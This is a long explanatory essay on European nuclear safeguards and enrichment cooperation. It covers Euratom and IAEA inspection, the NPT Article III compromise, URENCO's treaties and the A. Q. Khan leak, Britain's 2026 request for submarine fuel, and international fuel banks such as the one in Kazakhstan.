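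Euratom was also supposed to create a European nuclear industry that could compete abroad. *Rethinking Nuclear Integration*, a study of Euratom's French and Italian backers, concludes that it failed, and describes a crisis in 1965 and stagnation from 1967 to 1969. Euratom later turned toward research, including fusion. Shortages had been the main argument for central control of uranium supply, and once uranium was easy to buy, governments had little reason to give up their own suppliers and national champions. Inspection survived better, perhaps because members gave up less to accept it and because the United States had made it a condition of its help.

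### Why Washington let Europeans inspect themselves

Under a 1958 cooperation agreement, the United States would supply Euratom with enriched uranium, and Euratom, not the IAEA, would do the inspecting. In *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999), Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who later negotiated on the NPT, calls the agreement's wording on the IAEA weak. He writes that Euratom said only that it was ready to consult the agency about making their two systems reasonably compatible.

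American officials trusted Euratom partly because of how its safeguards were designed. The six member states wanted American reactors and fuel, so they borrowed from American domestic safeguards and the Baruch Plan, and they adopted inspection at any time and in any place to convince the Americans that they were serious. French inspectors also had their own reasons to watch German plants closely. American officials thought, too, that a common program with effective controls would be safer than competing national programs.

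The State Department also saw Euratom as a step toward a united Western Europe that would be a stronger partner against the Soviet Union, and American companies wanted the European reactor market. The United States opposed an independent European enrichment plant, fearing it would make weapons material. Supplying American fuel made such a plant less urgent and gave Washington leverage over its customers. Timerbaev writes that during the NPT talks the United States let it be known that it had stopped a fuel shipment on which West German power plants depended.

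The agreement hurt the IAEA, which was one year old. The US Atomic Energy Commission and its overseers in Congress were reluctant to accept it because they feared undermining an agency that the United States had largely created, but they gave in. Sterling Cole, the American who headed the IAEA, complained that Washington divided the world into countries it trusted, countries it trusted more, and countries it did not trust at all.

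### The Soviet objection

The Soviet Union had opposed Euratom before it existed. In July 1956 the Soviet government warned that the organization would serve Western military blocs and let a vengeful West Germany make atomic weapons, and proposed a nuclear organization for all of Europe instead. It repeated the warning in March 1957, adding that West Germany would be the target of a retaliatory nuclear strike. Timerbaev admits that Soviet officials knew their counterproposal had no chance, but wanted to try everything that might stop Euratom.

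In the 1960s the dispute moved to the negotiations over the NPT, whose Article III would set out the inspections for states without nuclear weapons. The first American draft, in August 1965, called for safeguards by the IAEA "or equivalent", which meant Euratom. Soviet negotiators called this self-monitoring and insisted on IAEA inspections. Some American officials understood the objection. William Foster, who led the American delegation, told President Johnson in December 1966 that Moscow would not accept America's allies inspecting one another. A White House adviser worried that other groups of countries would copy Euratom and create a "Sovatom" or an "Arabatom". Secretary of State Dean Rusk trusted Euratom's inspectors but did not know how to convince 120 other countries to trust them.

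West Germany and Italy opposed IAEA inspection just as strongly. The American negotiator George Bunn recalls in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006) that they did not want inspectors who might be Soviet citizens and were not sure they wanted to give up the right to nuclear weapons permanently. They also feared industrial espionage and resented a rule that exempted the nuclear powers. Japan also objected to the exemption, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*. To ease this complaint, the United States and Britain offered to open their own civil plants to inspection.

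### The compromise in Article III

An American official suggested that Euratom's inspectors work like a company's bookkeepers, with the IAEA's inspectors checking their work from time to time like outside auditors. This did not persuade the West German or Italian governments at first. In 1967, on a mountain railway above Lake Geneva, Timerbaev proposed to Bunn that states could make their agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". This would let the Euratom countries negotiate as a group without the treaty mentioning Euratom. Neither man had authority to offer this, so the Soviet and American delegations each reported the resulting draft to their capital as the other's idea.

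The Soviet delegation formally offered a version of Article III on September 1, 1967. Its leader, Alexei Roshchin, warned that naming Euratom in the text would endanger the whole project, according to an internal American history released by the U.S. Department of State (2018). West Germany called the draft a considerable step backward, and a senior Italian diplomat said the Soviets were out to destroy the European Community. A British ambassador thought the draft's vagueness might help, since Moscow could tolerate an interpretation that it would never accept in writing. The United States pressed Bonn until December, when President Johnson wrote to the West German chancellor. On January 18, 1968, the two superpowers presented a draft treaty that included Article III.

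Moscow had reasons to agree beyond the wording. It obtained IAEA inspection of West Germany and in return was willing to open its own allies to inspectors, though the allies did not seem pleased, according to an IAEA history. Soviet officials also believed that France, Belgium and the Netherlands did not want a German bomb either and would want to watch German plants. The fear that had helped to create Euratom made its inspectors somewhat more credible to an outsider, once they were backed by IAEA inspection.

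A larger Soviet worry had also eased by then. The United States had been considering a NATO nuclear force that West Germany would share in, while the Soviet Union insisted that states without nuclear weapons get no access to them in any form. The United States changed its plans, as PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025) describes, and the Soviet Union reportedly tolerated more limited arrangements within NATO. Without that change, better inspection of German reactors would probably not have satisfied the Soviet Union.

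### What the IAEA may check for itself

The Euratom states put off ratifying the NPT until they had inspection terms they liked, which gave them a strong bargaining position. After seven rounds of talks, they signed an agreement with the IAEA on April 5, 1973. Specialists call it INFCIRC/193, after the number of the circular in which the IAEA published *The Text of the Agreement* (1973). It came into force on February 21, 1977, according to a later IAEA circular.

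| | Euratom inspectors | IAEA inspectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What they check | Whether material goes to its declared use | Whether any material has gone to nuclear explosives |
| Where | Civil material in all member states, including France | Civil material in members without nuclear weapons |
| Access | Relevant places, records and people at all times | An agreed amount of inspection, at the same time as Euratom's |
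| If something is wrong | Penalties for the company | A report to the IAEA's board |

Under Article 3, the IAEA was to verify the findings of Euratom's system, partly through "independent measurements and observations". The accompanying protocol narrowed this by having IAEA inspectors observe Euratom's inspectors whenever that was enough. They could go further on the spot if they found it essential and urgent and had been unable to foresee the need. Euratom could object to individual inspectors, though repeated refusals would go to the IAEA's board. It could also keep sensitive plant designs on its own premises for the IAEA to examine there.

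David Fischer, an IAEA official, explained in *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement* that Euratom takes many samples of nuclear material and the IAEA checks its results by analyzing duplicates of some of them. Suppose that Euratom takes 100 samples, that 10 of its results are false, and that the IAEA retests 20 chosen at random. The chance that the IAEA misses all 10 is (80/100) × (79/99) × ... × (71/91), or about 10 percent. If its own measurements are accurate, it has about a 90 percent chance of catching at least one false result while analyzing a fifth of the samples. That chance falls to zero if the cheat knows which samples the IAEA will retest. Fischer made random selection a condition, along with the IAEA's ability to check the measurements of both Euratom and the operator.

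A plant on French soil with a German share could still escape IAEA inspection, though Euratom would inspect the civil material there. The agreement covers activities under a member's control anywhere, while Adenauer's promise covered only German territory. But American officials took "control" to mean something close to complete domination, and Soviet negotiators told them that the IAEA would not inspect a joint Franco-German facility at Grenoble.

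The arrangement soon proved wasteful because the two inspectorates sent people to the same plants and analyzed samples in separate laboratories. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples in Euratom countries and Euratom probably took at least as many, according to Thorstensen and Chitumbo in *Safeguards in the European Union*. Together they took about twice as many as they needed. *How Euratom evaluates five years new partnership approach IAEA* reports that a 1991 review by both organizations found the IAEA was putting far more effort into these countries than into others. Because the rival had distrusted self-inspection, these states were among the most heavily inspected in the world, even though few people still suspected them.

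In April 1992 the IAEA and Euratom agreed on a New Partnership Approach. They would share equipment and laboratories, and one inspector would do each job that two had done before. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, told its board that he would not delegate the agency's task to Euratom, and that the IAEA had to reach its own conclusions from all the information it needed. To make this possible, the inspectors fitted cameras and seals with devices that reveal tampering, and reviewed the recordings together. The IAEA's effort in these countries fell from about 3,000 inspector-days a year to about 1,200. The closure of two large plants accounts for part of the drop, but at one German fuel factory that kept operating, the effort fell from 450 inspector-days to 65.

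### Euratom, NATO and the German promise

NATO probably did more than Euratom to keep West Germany from building a bomb. Bonn joined the weapons talks with France and Italy only months after signing the Euratom treaty. In the mid-1960s, after years of Euratom inspection, it still had doubts about giving up nuclear weapons permanently. Inspectors could report what German companies did with their uranium, but a German government might still want a bomb because of the Soviet army across the border.

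NATO and the more than 200,000 American troops in West Germany also protected the country from that threat, and a secret weapons program would have put this protection at risk. Ifri's *The Franco-German Tandem* (2019) says that West Germany abandoned its national ambitions late and then came to see nuclear weapons mainly through NATO. But the alliance could also alarm Moscow, because the proposed NATO nuclear force would have brought West Germany closer to the bomb. American protection reassured the Soviet Union only after Washington had limited what it would share.

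Adenauer's promise mattered too, because it gave the other governments a clear commitment to hold West Germany to. But Euratom had no inspectors assigned specifically to verify it, and Moscow was reluctant to trust it. Euratom did check German civil nuclear material daily, which Bonn could accept because French civil plants were under the same rules. The United States might have got similar information from its own inspectors, as it had before 1958, but West Germany would then have been a supervised customer rather than an equal member.

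West Germany also made equal treatment a condition of joining the NPT. Willy Brandt, the foreign minister who did most to win West German acceptance of the treaty, insisted on full access to civil nuclear technology. Bunn recalls that Brandt and other West Europeans took this to include enriching uranium and separating plutonium, and that telling the Germans they could do neither was out of the question.

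## How does URENCO share enrichment while guarding the technology?

West Germany would not join the NPT without the right to enrich uranium, but a German-only enrichment plant would have frightened its neighbors and the Soviet Union. A jointly owned company offered a way to address both concerns. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo on March 4, 1970, just over three months after West Germany signed the NPT. The company they created, URENCO, now enriches uranium in all three countries and in the United States.

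### Why three governments pooled their centrifuges

The three governments gave mainly commercial reasons for cooperating. In the preamble, printed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971), they said they expected nuclear power to grow rapidly and wanted Europe to be able to fuel it. All three had made progress with centrifuges, and they thought cooperation would also help European integration. An interim secrecy agreement from the same day, printed in Tractatenblad's *Interim Agreement between the Government of the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (1970), includes the view that Western Europe should have substantial enrichment capacity.

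Until then, enrichment had been mainly an American and Soviet monopoly, according to Bannink's *URENCO 1970‒2020*, a critical history from a Dutch anti-nuclear archive. The United States had recently used its fuel shipments to pressure West Germany, so a European supplier had political value too.

The arrangement addressed fear of a German bomb, although the preamble does not mention it. URENCO's first plants were at Almelo and at Capenhurst in England. Until the Gronau plant opened in 1985, West Germany had a full share in the business but no URENCO plant on its own soil.

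The three partners also agreed to combine their research, which Eurodif's foreign shareholders could not do. Each URENCO country already knew how to build centrifuges, so the treaty had to control how they used shared knowledge as well as the uranium.

### The company and the committee above it

URENCO itself is an ordinary business that sells enrichment to power companies. The treaty gives each country the right to an equal share, which its government can hold or assign to a company. West Germany assigned its share to a private firm, URANIT, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Förderung und Forschung für Urananreicherung in Deutschland*. The British and Dutch states now own a third each, and two German utilities, RWE and E.ON, split the remaining third.

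By the end of 2012, URENCO could perform 16.9 million separative work units (SWU) a year and had nearly 30 percent of the world market, according to *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013). At 193 SWU per kilogram, that capacity could in theory turn natural uranium into about 87,500 kilograms of bomb material a year, enough for some 3,000 bombs. This potential is why governments did not leave supervision to the shareholders, though nobody suggests that URENCO could do this unnoticed.

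The three governments oversee URENCO through a Joint Committee, in which each has one vote and every decision must be unanimous. The committee approves the sites of major plants and any change in the company's ownership structure. It also decides whether centrifuges, enriched uranium or technical information may leave the three countries, and it can give the company binding orders.

The Joint Committee decides unanimously, so a single objection can stop the technology from spreading. The Dutch, for example, can block a sale that Britain and Germany both want. In the UN Security Council, by contrast, a veto can shield a violator. But the committee also cannot discipline a member government without that government's own vote. The treaty allows arbitration, but any of the three governments can prevent it by objecting on security grounds.

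### What Articles III, VI and VII require

Article III keeps the members from competing with their own company. No government may exploit centrifuge enrichment commercially outside the partnership, or help anyone else do so. A government that wants to start new commercial research must first offer it to the joint company, which has four months to accept. In return, the company must try to meet all orders from customers in the three countries. If it lacks the capacity, it must still fill an order once the customer's country agrees to provide any extra finance that the company and the other partners will not. The ban on enrichment outside the partnership covers only commercial work, a limit that later became important for Britain.

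Article VI sets two rules on nuclear weapons. The governments must ensure that nothing from the collaboration helps a state without nuclear weapons to acquire them. The treaty defines such a state as one that had not exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, which includes West Germany and the Netherlands but not Britain. The governments must also ensure that the joint companies do not make weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons. This second rule applies to all of URENCO's plants, including those in Britain.

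Article VII provides for verification, mostly through systems outside the treaty. It relied on Euratom in the Netherlands and West Germany, and on the government's own accounting rules in Britain. Any agreement with the IAEA also applied. The partners were to consult and exchange visits to make sure the procedures worked.

The rules on leaving are stricter than those of the NPT. A member could not give notice during the first ten years, and after that it must give a year's notice. A country that leaves is still bound by the duties on secrecy, peaceful use and safeguards until the partners agree on replacements. Those duties are only legal, and the country would still have the plant on its territory. The other members would have plants too, which is somewhat like the strategic balance that the Acheson-Lilienthal Report intended.

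### How A. Q. Khan took the designs

In May 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering laboratory that did contract work for Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland, the Dutch partner in URENCO. He never worked for URENCO itself and held only a limited security clearance, but he visited the Almelo plant, and in late 1974 he spent 16 days there helping to translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge. FDO moved him to less sensitive work in October 1975 after he aroused suspicion. That December he went to Pakistan, supposedly on holiday, and did not come back.

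Khan took designs and the names of companies that made the parts. Hibbs and Rengifo trace the secret nuclear programs of Pakistan, Libya and Iran to this theft. Pakistan counted as a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, so the partnership had produced the result that Article VI was meant to prevent.

Uranium accounting would not have caught Khan, because he did not need to take any uranium. The weakness was in the control of people and documents. Khan worked for a contractor, and he could see secrets from two national programs because his employer needed a translator and because pooling the research had put German designs in a Dutch building. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court threw out the verdict two years later because he had never properly received the summons.

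The partners were slow to fix the problem. According to Hibbs and Rengifo, agents working for Iraq also stole the technology, buying it from people who had worked for a German centrifuge manufacturer. Since at least the mid-1990s, the three countries have shared one system for protecting data, with support from their counterintelligence services and police. Later rules also require a government that suspects a leak to tell its partners promptly, investigate, and report what it has done to prevent another.

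### Plants that the owner cannot look inside

The larger change was to separate the people who run enrichment plants from the people who understand the centrifuges. Under this black-box model, a state hosts or uses equipment without access to the technology inside it. URENCO and its French competitor Orano (formerly Areva) buy their centrifuges from the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which they jointly own. ETC holds the designs and makes the machines, while the plant operators feed in uranium and sell the product.

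The governments built this system through three further treaties.

| Signed | Treaty | Parties | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | Washington | The three URENCO countries and the United States | A URENCO plant in the United States |
| 2005 | Cardiff | The three URENCO countries and France | Joint control of ETC, which supplies URENCO and Areva |
| 2011 | Paris | The four Cardiff countries and the United States | An Areva plant in the United States with ETC centrifuges |

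The Treaty of Washington (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992*, 1994) is stricter about military use than the Treaty of Almelo. Article III allows only peaceful, non-explosive use of the centrifuges, the plant and the uranium it enriches. The restriction also covers plutonium that forms when the uranium is used in a customer's reactor. The United States accepted these terms for a plant in New Mexico, which opened in 2010, although it already had thousands of nuclear weapons. Urenco (2017) describes its output as fuel for civil power stations.

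The restriction seems to have had some effect. The United States has no plant that can produce highly enriched uranium for its navy, and it has hired an American company, BWXT, to build a pilot plant for military enrichment. The treaty is probably one reason the government is not using the large centrifuge plant already in the country, though cost and secrecy may also have contributed.

Areva wanted centrifuges to replace an old French plant that enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion. The Treaty of Cardiff (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Agreement between the Governments of the United Kingdom of Great Britain*, 2007) set the conditions. France must keep any plant with ETC centrifuges under IAEA safeguards and must not let it make weapons-grade uranium. A committee of the four governments supervises ETC and again decides by unanimous vote. Under the treaty, owning shares in ETC, directly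 or indirectly, does not give anyone access to its secrets. Dutch lawmakers debated the treaty for two years before ratifying it, while Germany and Britain ratified it quickly.

The Treaty of Paris extended the arrangement to a second American plant, which Areva planned to build. It took effect on January 31, 2012, and the Washington treaty continued to govern the New Mexico site, according to Laka Foundation's *Treaty of Paris* (2011). Areva later dropped the project.

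In practice, the black-box arrangement has exceptions. ETC has had to give some classified information to nuclear regulators, who need to know that a plant is safe, and to the people who assemble the machines on site. In the United States, a small number of staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and at URENCO's American subsidiary received it.

The model also made ownership less sensitive. In 2013 the British and Dutch governments and the two German utilities were preparing to sell their shares, possibly to buyers in Asia or Canada. Hibbs and Rengifo thought this unlikely to spread the technology, since governments guard it and shareholders never see it. The Dutch government was more cautious and wanted the power to approve buyers, dismiss directors and remove voting rights, which potential buyers found unattractive. The same four owners still held URENCO in 2026.

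A black box protects the design better than it protects the plant, because a host government could still send in troops and try to run the machines, or take one apart. The model has not been tested with a host that badly wanted the technology, since the United States and France already had nuclear weapons and long experience of enrichment. This leaves a serious gap in the evidence for building black-box plants in a country like Iran.

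### Letting inspectors into the centrifuge hall

Inspectors posed a similar problem. From outside a centrifuge hall, they could weigh the uranium going in and coming out, but could not rule out that the operator had rearranged some of the pipes to make highly enriched uranium. Inside, inspectors whom the IAEA recruits from all over the world might learn things the governments wanted to keep secret.

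Between 1980 and 1983, the three URENCO countries worked out a compromise with Australia, Japan, the United States, Euratom and the IAEA in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. Inspectors would do most of their work outside the centrifuge hall, but several times a year they could ask to enter without warning, and the operator had to admit them within two hours. They would make 4 to 12 of these visits a year to a plant with a capacity of up to a million separative work units (SWU) a year.

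Two hours is long enough to find an escort and cover sensitive equipment, but much too short to rebuild a cascade. The inspectors follow an agreed route and compare the pipework with what they saw last time, looking for new connections or extra points where someone could feed in or draw off uranium. They can do this without seeing the rotors, which stay hidden inside their casings.

More frequent visits are more likely to coincide with an operator rearranging part of a hall. If the work takes 30 days and 12 visits fall at random through the year, the chance that at least one falls during the work is 1 − (335/365)¹², or about 64 percent. With 4 visits, it is about 29 percent. If the work takes only a week, 12 visits give a chance of about 21 percent.

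Those odds might deter a government that has a lot to lose, but they would not satisfy a nervous rival. The odds improved in the 1990s, when the IAEA began wiping surfaces in enrichment plants and analyzing the dust. Particles of highly enriched uranium can remain long after an operator has put the pipes back, so inspectors no longer have to visit during the cheating to detect it.

None of this helped with Khan's designs, which went into plants that Pakistan never opened to inspectors.

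### Britain asks for submarine fuel

On June 29, 2026, URENCO announced that the British government had formally asked it to help restore a domestic supply of fuel for military reactors. Britain's nuclear submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. Britain stopped making its own in 1962 and has since relied on the United States, which ended production in 1992 and is drawing on old stocks. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* suggests that Britain is worried about future deliveries.

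The Panel, a group of independent experts, thinks the treaties leave Britain two possible ways to enrich uranium for submarine reactors. One is to use URENCO's existing plant at Capenhurst. Article VI forbids weapons-grade uranium only for nuclear explosives, and Britain's agreement with the IAEA would let it withdraw the material from safeguards. But the Panel doubts that Britain's partners would let their civil company do this.

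A separate, government-run plant with ETC centrifuges would be easier. Article III bans only commercial enrichment outside the partnership, which a plant for the navy would not be. The peaceful-use rules bind the joint companies and states without nuclear weapons, so they would not cover a British military plant. The safeguards in Article VII would not apply either. The Treaty of Cardiff placed a restriction on France but added none on Britain.

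A clause that the Panel does not discuss may give the partners more of a say. Article IV of the Treaty of Almelo forbids a government to use information it received under the treaty outside the collaboration, unless the partners agree otherwise. The Treaty of Cardiff has a similar clause. Read literally, this restriction seems to cover the use of German or Dutch know-how in a British military plant. But the Almelo clause is subject to an annex on patents and industrial rights, and the Dutch government evidently does not regard the clause as an obstacle.

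Because URENCO and Orano own ETC equally, the Netherlands, Germany or France could also instruct its representatives on ETC's board to vote against supplying the centrifuges. France is very unlikely to do so, because its own ETC-equipped plant already supplies low-enriched uranium for French naval reactors. The Panel notes that such a vote would technically be an internal company matter, and the public might never hear about it.

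The Dutch foreign minister responded in a letter to parliament on the day of the announcement (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, 2026). In the International Panel on Fissile Materials' translation, the minister wrote that when the partners founded URENCO, Britain had kept open the option of using the technology for national defense, and that the company was obliged to cooperate. The minister added that the British plan "contributes to the collective security of the Netherlands and its allies". It is unclear whether anyone wrote the British reservation down in 1970. The treaty's wording leaves room for it, since the drafters could have banned all military use, as they did for the Americans in 1992.

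The reply is striking because the Netherlands is the most cautious member. In 2013 a European expert told Hibbs and Rengifo that the Netherlands would refuse to let a shareholder influence a decision with security implications. The Dutch worried then that secrets would reach outsiders, as they had through Khan. They were apparently less worried about an ally's submarines.

Germany has been much quieter and had made no public statement on the request by July. In August, the newspaper article *Deutscher Urananreicherer* (Wyputta, 2026) raised the question of a German veto. On November 13, the German press reported that the federal government planned to buy RWE and E.ON's one-third stake in URENCO. taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026) called the reasons geostrategic. According to BÖRSE ONLINE, a new €4 billion item for shares in energy companies had appeared in the draft budget the day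 before. The ministries would not comment.

Much of what is known about Berlin's motives comes from unnamed sources. *Tysklands energiplan* (Stenlund, 2026) relays a report that Britain had asked Germany to buy the shares and that Berlin wanted to keep out an American buyer. According to another newspaper, cited by BÖRSE ONLINE, members of the governing coalition said that URENCO itself was to make the submarine fuel, which would be the more controversial of the two routes. *Atomare Rüstung* (Wyputta, 2026) reports heavy criticism of the purchase, while *Kiesewetter begrüßt geplanten Urenco-Einstieg des Bundes* (2026) records support from Roderich Kiesewetter, a conservative defense politician.

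If these reports are right, Germany is unlikely to block the British plan, since it would be spending €4 billion partly at Britain's request. But it has not formally approved the plan. As a shareholder, the government would find it harder to stay silent, and its own representatives could vote on conditions for the work.

### Why Moscow's absence matters

URENCO settled a problem among its members. West Germany got its fuel industry without a national program, and the Dutch and the British accepted large-scale enrichment in a country that had occupied the Netherlands and bombed Britain. It is harder to say how much the company's design contributed, because all three countries were in NATO and relied on the same American protection.

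The Soviet Union was the rival with the most to fear from German centrifuges, but nobody invited it to join URENCO, and it had no seat on the Joint Committee and no share of the product. URENCO may have reassured Moscow slightly more than IAEA inspection alone, since a German government that wanted to divert uranium would have had to deceive its Dutch and British partners or win them over. But Moscow distrusted Euratom's inspectors and had no obvious reason to trust a company owned by NATO members any more.

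The British request partly supports that suspicion. The three governments can change what their technology is used for whenever they all agree, and they are most likely to agree when they feel threatened by the same rival. The Dutch minister defended the plan on those grounds, as a contribution to the allies' security.

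## Why did guaranteed fuel not stop states from enriching uranium?

URENCO let three governments enrich uranium together. Existing suppliers have preferred to offer most other countries a guaranteed supply of fuel if they agree not to build an enrichment plant. The guarantee is meant to hold even if a country's usual supplier cuts it off for political reasons. Here the rivals propose the arrangement and have to persuade the state whose plant they fear, which reverses the usual roles.

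Three fuel reserves now exist, but they have not persuaded Iran, the country that worried Western governments most, to give up enrichment. *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma* (Nephew and Clawson, 2025) points out that the reserve in Kazakhstan failed to convince Tehran to turn off its centrifuges. Iran received another offer of fuel in 2026.

### The studies of the 1970s and 1980s

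India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, and the oil crisis led governments to expect a great many new reactors. Both events made governments want to limit the number of countries with plants that could produce bomb material. Four international studies followed, which a group of independent experts later reviewed in the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005).

An IAEA study of regional fuel centers (1975–77) mainly covered reprocessing. It found shared plants technically sound but raised concerns that they would spread the technology and that the host country might obstruct its partners. The much larger International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (1977–80) concluded that no fuel cycle was inherently safer than the others, and that technical fixes could not make up for weak treaties. For states whose fuel supply was cut off, it suggested an international fuel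 bank and a network of suppliers that would replace one another's lost deliveries.

Neither remedy got further at the time. An expert group on storing plutonium under IAEA supervision ended without consensus in 1982. The Committee on Assurances of Supply met from 1980 to 1987 but could not agree on general principles or an emergency mechanism, partly because many countries without nuclear power rejected any piecemeal deal. The IAEA experts thought all these efforts had failed mainly because governments could not agree on what a state should have to promise in order to qualify. Orders for new reactors also slowed, and the problem seemed less urgent.

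### The bargain as the experts drew it up

Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, revived the idea in 2003 and appointed the expert group the next year. The group's options ranged from extra promises by enrichment companies, to guarantees by groups of governments or by the IAEA, to jointly owned plants. To get an IAEA guarantee, a state would probably have to give up its own enrichment and reprocessing and accept the additional protocol on inspections. The IAEA would step in only if a supply contract broke down for non-commercial reasons.

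The experts acknowledged that most customers had little need for guaranteed fuel. In two years, for example, one Finnish nuclear power plant had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies. The experts also saw a problem with reserves that existed only as promises by supplier countries, because the uranium would stay in the countries that nervous customers trusted least.

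The experts listed several peaceful reasons for wanting a national plant, and a fuel guarantee addresses only some of them. It could help a country that wants to depend less on foreigners or has had a bad experience with a supplier. It does not provide prestige, industrial benefits or a share of the enrichment market, though the experts thought that other inducements could make up for the lost prestige and industrial benefits. Because the list covers only peaceful reasons, it does not include wanting the option of a bomb.

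*From Theory to Reality*, Harvey's survey from about 2011, reports that the IAEA had twelve proposals before it by 2008. Austria wanted all civilian enrichment and reprocessing eventually to run through one international bank. Germany proposed an enrichment plant on land that some state would cede to the IAEA, with the technology hidden from the partners. These two plans came closest to the international ownership proposed in 1946. Harvey thought neither was likely to be approved soon, and governments chose to stockpile fuel instead.

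### Three reserves and a British promise

| | Angarsk, Russia | United States | Oskemen, Kazakhstan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Available from | December 2010 | August 2011 | October 2019 |
| Size | 120 tonnes | About 230 tonnes | 90 tonnes |
| Enough for a 1,000-megawatt reactor | Two full cores | Six reloads | One full core or three reloads |
| Owner | Russia | US Department of Energy | IAEA |
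| Cost | Uranium worth about $250 million, at Russia's expense | Sale of another 60 tonnes covers processing | About $150 million from donors |
| Who releases the fuel | Head of the IAEA | Energy Department, if the State Department agrees | Head of the IAEA |
| Known deliveries | None | None | None |

Russia has two ventures at Angarsk. One is the reserve, which Russia must sell at the market price when the IAEA asks. The other is a company, the International Uranium Enrichment Center, in which other countries can buy shares. Around 2011 Russia's Rosatom held 80 percent, and Kazakh and Ukrainian companies held 10 percent each. The company serves only countries that have no enrichment of their own, so it is closer to the original bargain than the reserve is. But it had attracted few shareholders, and Russia later invaded Ukraine, one of the countries with a stake.

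The American reserve began as 17.4 tonnes of surplus highly enriched uranium, which the Energy Department diluted to make reactor fuel. A foreign power company has to apply for the fuel through an American supplier. The department must then confirm that normal trade cannot solve the problem and that the buyer has "good nonproliferation credentials", according to the notice in the Federal Register (2011). The State Department has to agree, and the supplier needs an export license. The reserve would do little to reassure a country that feared an American embargo, since the government that imposed the embargo could also refuse the fuel.

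The IAEA owns the bank in Kazakhstan, which addresses that objection. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett to fund the bank if others gave $100 million. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the United States pledged $49.5 million, the European Union up to €25 million, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. Kazakhstan charges one euro a year in rent.

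Sources disagree about when the bank opened. Nephew and Clawson give 2021. The IAEA says the storage building opened in August 2017 and operations began on October 17, 2019, when the first 32 cylinders of uranium arrived. The last 28 arrived on December 10. A Russian plant enriched the uranium in that second shipment, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Final shipment of LEU arrived at the IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan* (2019), so even the IAEA's own reserve came partly from one of the big suppliers.

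Nobody had asked for any fuel from the IAEA's bank when a spokeswoman for the host plant described the stock to a Kazakh news agency, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The lack of requests fits the experts' view that the market was already supplying fuel reliably. It does not prove that the bank was a mistake, since insurance can be worth having even if it is never used.

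Britain offered a cheaper guarantee, which the IAEA's board approved in March 2011. A supplier government promises not to interrupt an enrichment contract, and the IAEA confirms that the customer is meeting its safeguards obligations. But the model text in the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011) contains a large exception, which lets the supplier suspend or revoke the export license if its international obligations or its own published licensing standards require it. Those standards include domestic law, which the supplier's parliament can change. Each agreement lasts at most three years. Harvey concedes that no court could punish a supplier that broke its promise, but argues that the supplier would be open to the charge of acting for purely political reasons.

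### A request to the bank in Kazakhstan

Suppose a country has one 1,000-megawatt reactor, and its supplier's government cancels the export license during a border dispute. For one reload, the country needs about 30 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, or 20 of the bank's 60 cylinders.

Under the conditions that Rauf (2015), a former IAEA official, sets out, a country can use the fuel bank only if it cannot get the uranium on the market, from another government or by any other means. A country that can buy from Orano or URENCO therefore does not qualify.

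If nobody will supply the fuel, the head of the IAEA checks the country's record. The country must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. The latest annual safeguards report must have found no diversion of declared material, and the IAEA's board must have no safeguards problem in that country under consideration. The head of the agency decides without a vote, so the supplier that cut off the fuel cannot rally votes against the request. But a majority of the board can still block the request by keeping a safeguards case open. The board was considering Iran's safeguards record when it approved the fuel bank in 2010, and Iran would have failed this test.

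The country then signs a supply agreement, promising to use the uranium only at the reactor that has lost its fuel supply, and not to enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on without the IAEA's consent. It also accepts liability for accidents and pays the full cost of restocking the bank. At the 2010 value of the Angarsk uranium, about $2 million a tonne, a reload would cost around $60 million.

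A country drawing on the IAEA fuel bank takes ownership of the uranium at the gate of the Ulba plant in Oskemen and has to arrange the transport. Kazakhstan is landlocked, and the usual route is by rail across Russia to St. Petersburg. Russia agreed in 2015 to let the IAEA's uranium through without interference. The first delivery to the bank came from France by truck, ship and train and took four weeks, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium*. If Russia were the supplier that cut the country off, the replacement fuel would probably have to cross Russia.

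The country still cannot refuel its reactor. A factory must first turn the hexafluoride into oxide pellets and load them into fuel assemblies made for that reactor, and the bank does not guarantee that anyone will do so. The bank stores hexafluoride because it keeps well and suits any reactor design, but it is also the form of uranium that centrifuges enrich. Thirty tonnes of it contain about 20 tonnes of uranium, which a country with a secret enrichment plant could turn into some 950 kilograms of bomb material, enough for more than 30 weapons. The supply agreement forbids this, and inspectors would be watching the material.

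Some supplier governments also wanted the IAEA to ask their permission before each delivery of uranium they had sold to the bank, which would have restored the political risk the bank was meant to remove. The IAEA's staff refused, and Rauf writes that the agency could buy only from sources that dropped the demand. The model agreement still requires the IAEA to meet its obligations to the countries where the uranium originated, so the bank is not completely independent of them.

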